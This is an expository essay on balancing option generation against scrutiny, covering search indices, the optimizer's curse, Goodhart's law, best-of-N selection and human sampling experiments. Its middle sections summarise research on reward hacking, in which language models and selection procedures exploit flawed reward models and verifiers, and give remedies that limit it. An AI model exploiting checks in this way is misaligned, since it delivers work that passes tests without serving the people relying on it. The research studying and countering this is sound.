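With 64 candidates and 384 checks, there are six rounds of 64 checks. Each remaining candidate gets 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 checks in successive rounds, so the two finalists receive 63 each. An even split would give every candidate six. The eight candidates that survive the first three rounds receive 65 percent of all the checks, while the 32 that drop out after the first round receive 8 percent.

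Halving lets the agent consider far more candidates than the square-root rule does for the same budget. If each of N candidates starts with one check, halving takes N × log₂N checks in all, so 10,240 checks are enough for 1,024 candidates, compared with about 100 under the square-root rule. The share of the budget that goes to first checks still falls as the budget grows, from 17 percent at 384 checks to 10 percent at 10,240.

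Moreno-Bote and colleagues examine a more flexible version, in which the agent samples in waves. It decides beforehand how many options each wave will cover, then gives each wave to the options with the most successes so far. The best plans start with many options and narrow to a few, and they cover more options overall than the best plan without feedback. But the square-root rule, which uses no feedback, performs less than 9 percent worse than these plans at every budget the researchers tried. With uniform pass rates, seeing results early affects how many options the agent should sample much more than how well it does.

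Early elimination can also remove the best candidate. In the example with 64 candidates, the first cut depends on one check per candidate, so a single unlucky result is enough, and the 320 remaining checks can't bring the candidate back. Starting with 32 candidates would leave enough budget for two checks each in the first round, with some to spare, but the best candidate might not be among them.

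### Returning to the search for new options

Halving starts from a complete list, but in practice the engineer can test a draft, draw another, and go back to the first. In *Searching for "Arms"*, Fershtman and Pavan (2025) model an agent that alternates in this way, where "arms" are the options in a slot-machine problem. In each period, the agent either uses an option it knows, which yields a payoff and reveals more about that option, or pays to search, which adds a random set of new options to its list. Later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. Their main application is a buyer, such as a city, that can keep hiring contractors it knows or look for others.

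They prove that the agent can make the best choice by giving each known option a score, called an index, and giving search an index as well. In every period, it picks whatever has the highest. The index of a known option is the highest average payoff the agent can expect from it per period, with later periods discounted, if it uses the option for a while and stops at the best moment:

index = highest possible value of E[discounted payoffs until stopping] / E[discounted periods until stopping].

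Search has a similar index, but to calculate it, the agent must also plan what it will do with the options it finds, including when to search again. The calculation leaves out the options the agent already has.

For example, suppose a payoff counts for 0.9 as much with each period's delay, and a search takes one period and costs 1. With probability 0.2 it finds a contractor worth 10 in every later period, and otherwise it finds one worth 2. The city learns which as soon as it finds the contractor. A constant payoff of 10 has a discounted total of 100 and covers 10 discounted periods, so the index of search is

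(−1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 100) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10) = 17/2.8 ≈ 6.1.

The city should therefore search if its best known contractor is worth less than about 6.1 per period. Better search doesn't necessarily change this threshold. If the worse contractors were worth 5 instead of 2, the index of search would still be 6.1, because the city would rather search again than settle for a contractor worth 5.

Suppose the city's current contractor is worth 5 and the prospects of search stay the same. The index of search then stays at 6.1, and the current contractor's index stays at 5 because it changes only when the city hires that contractor. The city therefore searches until it finds a contractor worth 10 and never goes back to the old one. Fershtman and Pavan prove that whenever search is stationary, as here, or improving, an agent that starts searching has no need to return to any option it had before.

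If search deteriorates, old options can become attractive again. Suppose the first search has a 0.2 chance of finding a contractor worth 10 and the second only a 0.1 chance. The index of search starts at 6.1 and falls to (−1 + 9)/(1 + 0.9), or about 4.2, after one attempt. The city searches once, and if it finds only a contractor worth 2, it goes back to the one worth 5. When search is stationary or deteriorating, the agent can decide whether to search as if the next search were its last.

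The engineer is in a similar position. While new ideas come as easily as before, she has little reason to return to a draft she has set aside. Once she starts running out of ideas, further work on old drafts becomes worthwhile again. This result assumes that the options are independent. If her brackets share an unknown difficulty, several failures among new drafts suggest that the problem is hard and that an old draft's failures weren't due to a flaw particular to that draft. She may then have reason to return to it even if she hasn't run out of ideas.

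### Why the index fails when the agent must pick one

Fershtman and Pavan's index works because the agent earns as it goes. An option it sets aside stays unchanged and available, so leaving it only delays its payoffs. The other options affect when the agent should leave an option, but not that option's payoff per period. But when the engineer chooses a bracket to submit, her tests earn nothing and only the final choice counts. How much it is worth to test a draft then depends on what she would submit if it failed. That is why, in Hay and colleagues' example, adding an option certain to be worth 1 made another option worth checking when it hadn't been before.

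Independence alone does not guarantee that an index exists. Fershtman and Pavan give an example with two machines, where each period of delay multiplies a payoff's value by 0.9. The first machine pays 1,000 once and then either 1 or 10 per period, with equal probability. The second offers a permanent choice between a single payment of 100 and payments of 11 in every period. The agent should use the first machine once and see which payoff follows. If the first machine will pay 10 from then on, taking the 100 and returning to it is worth 190, while 11 per period is worth 110. If it will pay only 1, taking the 100 and returning is worth 109, slightly less than the steady 11. The best way to use the second machine therefore depends on the first machine's later payoff, which a score for the second machine alone can't take into account.

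Searching has an index even though it opens up further decisions, because the best order in which to use newly found options doesn't depend on which options the agent already has. The older options affect only when the agent should stop using the new ones.

Fershtman and Pavan find that an index still works in some problems with a final, irreversible choice. One sufficient condition is that once the agent has checked an option enough to be allowed to choose it, the value of choosing it either falls below the value of taking nothing or never goes down with further checks. The simplest case is a set of closed boxes, each holding a prize whose value the agent learns in full by paying to open the box once. An index works there even if the agent can search for more boxes.

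The engineer's bracket tests don't meet the condition. If a draft has passed three tests, a failure in the fourth lowers its estimated pass rate from 0.80 to 0.67, but she may still prefer submitting it to withdrawing. Whether a fifth test is worthwhile depends on how close her next-best draft is.

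## Theory: when checking removes exploitative solutions and when it selects them

So far, a better choice has meant a higher actual score on the agent's own objective. That isn't enough for the engineer if her lattice bracket holds 40 kilograms in every load test and then cracks in flight. Whether more scrutiny steers her away from it depends on which part of its score is misleading. Every estimate has three parts:

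estimated score = worth by the intended goal + objective error + estimation error.

The first two add up to the candidate's actual score on the objective, so further checks reduce only estimation error. If the checks are independent and right on average, each with standard deviation σ, the average of n checks has standard deviation σ/√n, so four checks halve the error and sixteen cut it to a quarter.

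### The optimizer's curse

Checks can be right on average for every candidate and still overrate the one the agent picks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proved that an agent that always takes the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen candidate with the one that is actually best. The chosen candidate has an estimate at least as high and an actual score no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large as the best candidate's, which averages zero.

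When all the candidates have the same actual score and the errors are normal, the agent overrates its choice by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates and 1.54 with ten. With thirty, the average is about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Generating more candidates can improve the choice while also increasing how much the agent overrates it.

Scrutiny reduces the disappointment. Suppose three candidates have actual scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the error in a single check has a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original figures, put the chance of choosing the best at 73 percent and the average overestimate at 0.54. Rescaling their figures shows that with four checks per candidate, the agent would choose the best 92 percent of the time and overrate its choice by about 0.1. With nine, it would choose the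 best 98 percent of the time and overrate its choice by about 0.02.

Smith and Winkler correct the remaining disappointment by combining each estimate with a prior. If actual scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each check's error has a standard deviation of 2, the agent should multiply an estimate based on n checks by 1/(1 + 4/n). This factor is one-fifth after one check and four-fifths after sixteen. When every candidate is equally uncertain, the correction lowers expectations without changing the ranking.

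Correcting for noise can change the ranking of options when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. One box is marked 50, which is exact. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their estimates can be off by almost 20 in either direction, and the highest is 60. Someone who knows how noisy those nine estimates are should take the box marked 50.

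### What happens to objective error

Picking the highest estimate also favors candidates with high objective error, and more checks strengthen that tendency. Suppose ten candidates vary independently in worth and in objective error, each with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single check has a standard deviation of 2. The chosen candidate then has these averages:

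| Part of the winner's estimate | One check per candidate | Sixteen checks per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Worth by the intended goal | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Objective error | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Estimation error | 2.51 | 0.26 |

The extra checks make the agent better at finding candidates with high actual scores, and in this example worth and objective error contribute equally to those scores. The winner after sixteen checks therefore has more objective error than the winner after one, but it is also better by the intended goal, so a flawed objective is not in itself a reason to avoid scrutiny.

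*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, optimizing the measure does little damage. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

As a simpler case, suppose worth is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an objective error adds 10 to the score of one candidate in a hundred. A candidate whose actual score is 3 is almost certainly worth 3, while one whose actual score is 10 almost certainly has the error and is worth about 0 on average. An agent that can measure scores precisely will choose the candidate that scores 10.

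### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes for the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which help to show what repeated checks do not remove.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, as in the table of ten candidates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as probably the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. However, to correct for objective error, the engineer would need to know how far brackets' load-test scores usually differ from their worth in flight, and she can't learn that from more load tests.

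Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Solid brackets that carry more weight may also last longer in flight, but this may stop being true for lattices with very thin struts. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they can withstand. Averaging many readings from such a gauge makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error. According to the edge instantiation argument, powerful optimizers will regularly end up in regions like this.

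Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure, or something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. If the engineer thickens her bracket only where the laboratory's clamp grips it, she raises its load-test score without making it last longer in flight. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example. A reward model, a program trained to score answers, might learn to favor long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

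Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different aims. Suppose the engineer pays a contractor for each draft that passes her load test. The contractor has a reason to learn the test's weaknesses and exploit them, so the drafts she receives have more hidden faults than drafts drawn at random. Gao and colleagues warn that their measurements may not extend to this case, because the models they used were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

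### A working exploit and an unreliable one

Suppose the engineer must choose between her lattice, which is an exploitative solution, or exploit for short, and a solid bracket that serves the intended goal well. The lattice has an actual score of 12, made up of a worth of 2 and an objective error of 10. The solid bracket has a score of 10, all of it worth. Each check has a standard deviation of 4. She checks both n times and submits the one with the higher average, so

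P(she submits the lattice) = Φ[(12 − 10)√n / (4√2)],

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. She submits the lattice 64 percent of the time after one check each, 76 percent after four and 92 percent after sixteen. Her average score on the objective rises from 11.3 after one check to 11.8 after sixteen, while the average worth of what she submits falls from 4.9 to 2.6.

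Now suppose some prints of the lattice snap under the load, which lowers its actual score to 8, though its worth is still 2. She submits it 36 percent of the time after checking each option once and 8 percent of the time after checking each sixteen times. The average worth of her choice rises from 7.1 to 9.4.

In both cases, more checks make her more likely to submit the bracket that actually scores higher. If half of these decisions involved the lattice that scores 12 and half the one that scores 8, she would submit an exploit 50 percent of the time however many checks she ran. The checks would change only which exploits she submitted. The lattice that scores 12 would make up 64 percent of them after one check and 92 percent after sixteen. If four in five decisions involved the lattice that scores 8, she would submit an exploit 42 percent of the time after one check and 25 percent of the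 time after sixteen.

The case for scrutiny as a safeguard depends on most exploits being unreliable. A strange plan often looks good only because a quick estimate left something out. A finer simulation may show that the struts buckle or that the bracket blocks the camera's lens, and the client would reject either design. The engineer may also have designed for 40 pounds instead of 40 kilograms, a mistake that rereading the brief would expose. All these plans do badly by the agent's own objective, so the agent has a reason to look for the problems.

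The same reasoning works against the engineer when the exploit is real. Before anyone tests it, an unusual plan is a gamble, and a cautious agent may prefer a familiar one. Ben-Haim describes a rule of this kind, which sets a minimum acceptable outcome and picks the option that can withstand the largest error before falling below it:

robustness = (estimate − minimum acceptable outcome) / scale of the error.

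Suppose the minimum is 8. The solid bracket has an estimate of 10 and an error scale of 1, so its robustness is 2. The lattice has an estimate of 12 but an error scale of 4, so its robustness is 1, and the agent rejects it. If sixteen checks confirm the estimate of 12 and reduce the error scale to 1, the lattice's robustness rises to 4 and the agent chooses it, so caution no longer protects the engineer from the exploit once it has been tested.

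When checks measure only the objective, their effect therefore depends on whether the exploit actually scores higher than the best honest alternative. More checking makes the agent more likely to choose the exploit if it scores higher, and less likely if it scores lower. Higher stakes usually justify more checks, so they strengthen whichever effect applies.

### Checks of the intended goal

A vibration test can reject the lattice however well it does under load. Suppose the engineer has several tests of how a bracket will perform in flight. Each one independently catches half of the exploits that tests of this kind can detect, but they all share a blind spot that covers 10 percent of exploits. For example, they might all take place at room temperature, while some brackets turn brittle in the cold. The chance that an exploit gets past k tests is

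0.10 + 0.90 × (1/2)^k.

The share of exploits that survive testing is 55 percent after one test, 21 percent after three and 13 percent after five, and it never falls below 10 percent. Without the blind spot, five tests would miss only 3 percent. The surviving exploits also become harder to find, because the share of them in the blind spot rises from 18 percent after one test to 78 percent after five. A sixth test of the same kind therefore adds little.

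Adding a different kind of test catches more exploits than repeating the same kind. Suppose a cold-chamber test also can never detect 10 percent of exploits and catches half of the rest, and that whether it catches an exploit is independent of whether a room-temperature test does. Three room-temperature tests and two cold ones together miss 7 percent of exploits, while five room-temperature tests miss 13 percent. Five of each miss 1.6 percent, while ten room-temperature tests still miss 10 percent.

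The same test may both measure the objective more accurately and reveal whether a bracket serves the intended goal. Suppose each test of the lattice that scores 12 does both, and the engineer discards the lattice if any test exposes it as an exploit. Suppose also that the tests never wrongly reject the solid bracket. She submits the lattice 35 percent of the time after one test and 10 percent after five. The rate falls to just under 9 percent after eight or nine tests, then climbs slowly back toward 10 percent. By then the tests have caught nearly every exploit they can detect, and further tests mainly make her more confident that the lattice scores higher.

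Agreement among checks can also be misleading. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, used language models to write 42 scoring rules for computer programs that solve logic problems. They combined the rankings, giving more weight to rules whose rankings agreed more with the others. They point out that if most rules share an error, their agreement increases one another's weight, and the method can't distinguish an informed majority from an echo chamber.

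Suppose three of five rules share a flaw and two are sound, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between rules of the same type and 0.1 between rules of different types. Zhang and colleagues weight a rule by its median correlation with the others, which is 0.5 for each flawed rule and 0.1 for each sound one. The flawed rules together get 88 percent of the weight, ignoring an adjustment for a rule's age, compared with 60 percent in an equal vote.

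Zhang and colleagues address this by having another language model review the rules and adjust their weights. A run with this reviewer produced programs that solved problems with up to 1,280 variables, compared with 905 in a run without it. The difference could easily be chance, because each figure comes from a single run, and two runs that used one fixed rule written by an expert reached 2,560 and 640.

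Shared errors also matter in training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model learned to produce answers that a verifier would accept. The share of accepted answers kept rising, but the share of correct ones eventually fell, because nothing in the training data separated correct answers from accepted errors. Exploits became less common when additional audits covered more of them.

### More candidates against the same check

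Generation increases the chance that an exploit is available at all. If 1 percent of candidates are exploits, a pool of N candidates contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^N. Suppose every exploit that gets past the tests outscores every honest candidate, so the engineer submits one whenever at least one survives. With the room-temperature tests from before:

| Candidates | Pool contains an exploit | An exploit survives one test | An exploit survives five tests | An exploit survives any number of tests |
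|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% | 12% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 94% | 47% | 39% |

A screening procedure that works well for ten candidates therefore fails about half the time for 500, even though each candidate gets as much scrutiny as before. Adding more tests of the same kind, however many, cannot bring the risk for 500 candidates back to 12 percent, but adding five cold-chamber tests lowers it to about 8 percent.

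The engineer doesn't have to test all 500 candidates. She can start with the highest-scoring one and move to the next whenever one fails a test. With an average of five exploits in the pool, she would usually run fewer than thirty tests instead of 2,500. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends something similar, trying hardest to disprove the options that look best. Testing in this order doesn't change the probabilities in the table, because an exploit that can pass all five tests will pass them whenever she reaches it.

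The table does not account for honest candidates also improving as the pool grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If scores are normally distributed and those of incorrect answers vary widely, adding candidates can make the choice worse.

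Suppose a verifier scores a model's answers, half of which are correct. Correct answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect ones have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The top score among three answers is typically about 1.8, and 69 percent of answers with that score are correct. Among ten answers, the top score is typically about 2.7, and 54 percent of answers with that score are correct. Among a hundred, it is typically about 4.4, and only 6 percent are correct. Scoring each answer several times and averaging would help if incorrect answers' scores varied so widely because of random noise, but wrong answers that the verifier consistently overrates would still be chosen.

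Flawed scores don't always make results worse as N grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers 60 robot-control cases in which raising N from 1 to 75 with flawed verifiers reduced constraint violations from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. A perfect verifier reduced them to 4.5 percent, so the flawed ones achieved only about a fifth of the possible reduction.

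### Formal limits on best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how far best-of-N can fall short when its reward model is imperfect. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, and measuring rewards from 0 to 1, they show that the shortfall is at most about

C/N + ε√N.

Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. C measures how rarely the language model produces answers as good as those in the comparison, so a C of 10 means that roughly one answer in ten is good enough. As N grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second rises because the pool is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one.

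The second term grows because a reward model can have a small average error and still be very wrong about a rare answer. If it overrates one answer in N by ε√N and is right about all the others, its average squared error is (1/N) × ε²N, or ε². With ε = 0.01, it could overrate one answer in 10,000 by the full range of 1. The chance of sampling that answer at least once is about 0.1 percent with ten samples and 63 percent with 10,000.

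With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the shortfall is 0.20 when N is 100, about 0.19 at the best N of roughly 160, and 0.33 when N is 1,000. At 10,000 it reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits, and actual performance can be much better. But Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows in proportion to ε√N, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove this growth.

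More scrutiny reduces only the part of ε that comes from estimation error. The error in the objective remains, so with enough candidates the limit becomes useless again, however many readings the agent takes.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) conclude that the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as N grows. Quality can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak in the rise-and-fall case the hacking threshold.

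Suppose an answer's quality equals its percentile by score, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1 percent of answers are worthless exploits. The average quality of best-of-N is then

[N/(N + 1)] × 0.99^(N + 1).

It rises from 0.49 for one answer to a peak of 0.81 for about ten, then falls to 0.36 for 100 and below 0.01 for 500. Without the exploits, it would be 0.99 for 100.

Khalaf and colleagues state their result for any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose answers scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good, as are those above the 99.9th, and all others are bad. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 40 percent of the time when N is 1, 61 percent when it is 3, 7 percent when it is 30 and 63 percent when it is 1,000, so the trend changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, as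 in the example with worthless exploits. An engineer who sees quality rising steadily or starting to fall can't assume the trend will continue unless she knows something about the answers with the highest scores.

### Remedies

Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can increase an answer's chance of selection. It sets a cutoff and accepts answers at random, with a probability proportional to how far their scores exceed it. Suppose a language model gives four equally likely answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. Best-of-N with a large N would almost always return the one scoring 1.0. At one setting of the method's caution parameter, the cutoff is 0.4. The answer scoring 0.6 exceeds it by 0.2 and the one scoring 1.0 exceeds it by 0.6, so the method returns them 25 percent and 75 percent of the time, respectively.

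At that setting, no answer can become more than three times as likely as it was in the language model's ordinary output. If 1 percent of answers were exploits and the cutoff and setting stayed the same, the method would return an exploit at most about 3 percent of the time, however many answers it drew. Best-of-500 would return one 99 percent of the time if exploits always scored highest. The same cap applies to excellent honest answers that the language model rarely produces, which is a drawback when good options are rare.

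Huang and colleagues prove that the pessimistic method's worst-case guarantee does not get worse as N increases and that no method can do substantially better with the same information. Its best guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε, while best-of-N's generally shrinks only as ε^(2/3). They tested both methods on mathematics and science questions, using 8,192 answers per question. With the weakest of four reward models on grade-school mathematics, best-of-N reduced one language model's accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method left it about the same. With better reward models, many of the differences were not statistically significant. A possible reason is that, in theory, well-tuned best-of-N should already be close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

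That guarantee allows for the worst errors consistent with a given ε. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another pessimistic method, which relies on real reward models making less damaging errors than these and doesn't require retraining them. It also cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, which is expected if the models share some errors.

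Khalaf and colleagues instead adjust how strongly the agent selects for score. In Soft Best-of-n, the chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is 0, the agent picks at random, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 0.5, a candidate that scores 12 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 10. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and comes very close to the best possible trade-off between scoring high and staying near the language model's usual answers.

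The HedgeTune algorithm chooses the setting by finding the point where selecting more strongly for score stops improving true quality. In a test on 60,000 answers, the researchers made the reward model's scores run opposite to true quality among the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more candidates, well-tuned Soft Best-of-n achieved roughly 10 percent higher true quality than best-of-N. Some reward models trained on imperfect preference data were misleading throughout, and for those the best setting ignored the scores altogether.

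HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, so someone must check those answers against the intended goal at least once. The sample must also include exploits. If they make up 1 percent of answers, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none. In the example with worthless exploits, quality in such a sample would rise with score throughout, and HedgeTune would set the number of candidates as high as possible.

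## Experiments with people

People making a decision usually don't know how common good options are and have no formula for dividing their time between finding new options and checking the ones they have. Psychologists have used two kinds of task to study how people handle this. In sampling tasks, the experimenter supplies a list of options and limits how much people can check them. In option-generation tasks, people think of the options themselves.

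### Sampling apricot suppliers

In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, Vidal, Soto-Faraco and Moreno-Bote asked people to play a buyer who needs 100 apricots from a single supplier. Each supplier has a hidden proportion of good apricots. Before each purchase, the player receives some coins, and each coin buys one sample apricot from any supplier. The player must assign every coin before seeing any results and can then buy only from a supplier they have sampled. The player tries to collect as many good apricots as possible over the whole game.

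The researchers ran four versions with 126 people in total:

| Coins per purchase | Suppliers | Environments per person | Purchases per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 10 | Three | 216 | 18 |
| 2 to 10 | 10 | One | 72 | 45 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | 32 | Three | 120 | 18 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | 32 | One | 40 | 45 |

On average, 25 percent of a supplier's apricots were good in the poor environment, 50 percent in the neutral one and 75 percent in the rich one. The researchers told players in words which kind of environment they were in.

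With two or three coins, people sampled almost as many suppliers as they had coins. The number of suppliers per coin fell gradually as the budget grew, to about 0.4 at the highest budgets. At that ratio, people with 32 coins sampled about 13 suppliers and spent roughly 60 percent of their coins on repeat samples. The share of coins spent on scrutiny therefore grew with the budget, as it does under the optimal policy.

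To compare people with that policy, the researchers fitted a formula in which the number of suppliers equals the number of coins raised to some power. An exponent of 1 means that every coin goes to a new supplier, and a lower exponent means more repeat samples. The last two columns of this table apply the formula to a budget of 32 coins:

| Environment | Exponent, people | Exponent, optimal | Suppliers sampled, people | Suppliers sampled, optimal |
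|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.795 | 0.877 | 16 | 21 |
| Neutral | 0.705 | 0.732 | 12 | 13 |
| Rich | 0.688 | 0.612 | 11 | 8 |

The optimal exponents are higher than the square-root rule's one-half because the fit includes small budgets, where every coin should go to a new supplier.

People sampled too few suppliers when good ones were rare and too many when they were common. In the neutral environment, the difference from the optimum could be chance. Since the errors run in opposite directions, they don't show a general preference for either new options or more checking. People adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, as they would if they underestimated how extreme the poor and rich environments were. Practice brought them closer to the optimum in the second half of a block in both of these environments. They also carried habits over from one environment to the next, sampling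 too widely after a poor environment and too narrowly after a rich one.

Players also divided their coins too evenly among the suppliers they sampled. An even split often ends in a tie, such as when two suppliers each provide two good samples out of two and the buyer has to guess between them. An uneven split can avoid this, because three good samples out of three are better evidence than one out of one. When players sampled several suppliers and repeated some, they finished with one supplier before starting on the next in 40 percent of cases, and sampled every supplier once before repeating any in only 22 percent. The researchers suggest that people think more about how thoroughly to check each supplier than about how many to check.

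These mistakes had little effect. When the best policy included repeat samples, players collected about 9 percent fewer good apricots than the optimum in the poor environment and about 2.5 percent fewer in the other two. In almost 97 percent of purchases, they chose the supplier with the highest proportion of good samples, so most of the loss probably came from how they divided the coins.

The task makes the decision easier than it usually is. Players can see every supplier from the start, so they never have to estimate the value of options they haven't thought of. A new supplier also takes no more effort to sample than a familiar one, whereas an engineer may need a day to draw a new bracket and only an hour to test it.

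### One budget for several decisions

In *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, Vidal, Damiani and colleagues (2025) let players decide how much to spend on each purchase. The budget covered 10 or 20 purchases and averaged two, three or four coins per purchase. Players could save coins for later by skipping sampling and buying from a random supplier. Twenty people played in a poor environment and twenty in a rich one.

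Within each purchase, the balance between new suppliers and repeat samples was close to optimal. The average exponent was 0.95 in the poor environment, where the optimum was 0.99, and 0.76 in the rich one, where it was 0.73. Neither difference was statistically significant. Vidal and colleagues suggest that more freedom may improve people's choices, but note that the two studies used different budgets and can't be formally compared. Players in this study mostly spent only a few coins at a time. With fewer than six coins in the poor environment, the best policy is easy to follow, since it gives each coin to a different supplier.

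Players were less successful at dividing coins among purchases. In the poor environment, the gain per coin is highest when the buyer spends three coins on a purchase. The best policy with 20 coins for 10 purchases is therefore to spend at least three coins on each of six purchases and none on the other four. This policy yields an average of 34.3 good apricots per purchase, compared with 33.0 for spending two coins every time. In the rich environment, the gain per coin is highest at two coins, so equal spending is best.

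When players had an average of two coins per purchase, they skipped sampling 23 percent of the time in the poor environment and 18 percent in the rich one, not a significant difference. They usually skipped by choice, since across all budgets they still had coins left in 84 percent of the purchases where they didn't sample. Overall, players lost about 3 percent of their apricots by departing from the best spending pattern.

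To explain these departures, Vidal and colleagues fitted a model in which players, besides wanting apricots, may like varying how much they spend, dislike leaving a purchase to chance, and want the samples to produce a single clear winner. The best-fitting model included all three motives in the rich environment but left out the wish for a clear winner in the poor one. Someone who wants a clear winner has a reason to keep checking even when two options are so close that the choice hardly matters. However, the researchers inferred these motives from spending patterns, which other motives might also produce.

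The stakes were low. Players earned between 9.30 and 10.60 euros for an hour, depending partly on their score, and the top three in each environment won prizes of 5 to 20 euros. Neither apricot study varied the payoffs to see whether people with more to lose would sample more suppliers or check each one more carefully.

### How options come to mind

Outside the laboratory, people rarely start with a list of options. Kalis and colleagues give the example of someone who misses a train and has to think of a way to spend the time until the next one. Some psychologists think people generate options mainly by drawing on memory. In their account, a feature of the problem brings one idea to mind, and that idea brings up related ones. When no more ideas come, the person looks for a new cue. Others think people also need to transform ideas, for instance by drawing an analogy or looking at the problem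 from another perspective.

Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, tested these explanations with 141 students. The students had six minutes for each of three problems: parking in a city center, raising money for a children's charity and saving energy at home. They listed as many options as they could and then chose the best. Separate tests measured their memory, attention and reasoning, and how many uses they could think of for a brick, a staple and a tire.

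Students who thought of more uses for these objects also listed more options. This ability explained 14 to 19 percent of the variation in the number of options, even after the researchers accounted for the other tests and for knowledge of the problem. But it explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well students applied given rules to choose among DVD players, while the tests of memory, attention, reasoning and word fluency explained 37 percent. Generating options and comparing them therefore seem to depend on different abilities. Someone who is good at comparing options but slow to think of them may gain less than the average person from an hour of brainstorming.

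Kalis and colleagues suggest that people may evaluate options as they form them because they have learned to associate certain actions with rewards. They distinguish an option's intrinsic value (how pleasant it is to carry out) from its extrinsic value (how well it serves a goal). For someone trying to get fit, a 10-kilometer run in cold rain has low intrinsic value but may have high extrinsic value. If pleasant options come to mind more easily, a person could carefully compare every option they thought of and still miss the most useful one. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether people rely on different values when generating options than when choosing among them.

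### First ideas in handball and chess

The case against generating more options comes mostly from sport. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, studied how handball players generate options and choose among them. Their theory is that people in familiar situations tend to think of the best options first, so they do well to generate only a few and pick the first. According to Del Missier and colleagues, the players' later options did tend to be worse than their earlier ones. Players who generated more options also made poorer choices and were less consistent.

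This is the clearest sign in these studies that generating more options can make choices worse, but it doesn't establish the cause. Players who found a situation confusing may have listed more options and also chosen badly, even if the extra options did no harm. *When to blink and when to think* found that, among 54 handball players, those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also more intuitive than the other players, so skill could explain some of the difference.

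Chess gives players more time and makes their choices easier to judge. According to Del Missier and colleagues, *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) found that players usually came up with some good moves, and that their earlier moves tended to be better than their later ones. But it also found that even experienced players' lists of moves fell well short of the best possible.

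*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) examined what experts gain from thinking longer. According to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012), the researchers gave expert players complex positions, varied how long they could think before choosing a move, and found that they chose better moves when they thought longer. This is evidence against always playing the first idea, but it does not by itself show whether players found a new move or discovered a flaw in an old one.

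Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating generation from scrutiny in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. They gave 92 players four positions each. For each position, a player had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and then four minutes to work out the consequences and make a final choice. The second stage was for generating options and the third mainly for scrutinizing them.

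The players kept their first move in only 37 percent of cases. Chess experts rated the moves chosen under time pressure 2.32 on average, and those chosen without it 2.93. The average rating rose more in tactical positions (from 2.22 to 3.11), where players need to find a concrete move at once, than in strategic ones (from 2.41 to 2.75), which leave more room for long-term planning.

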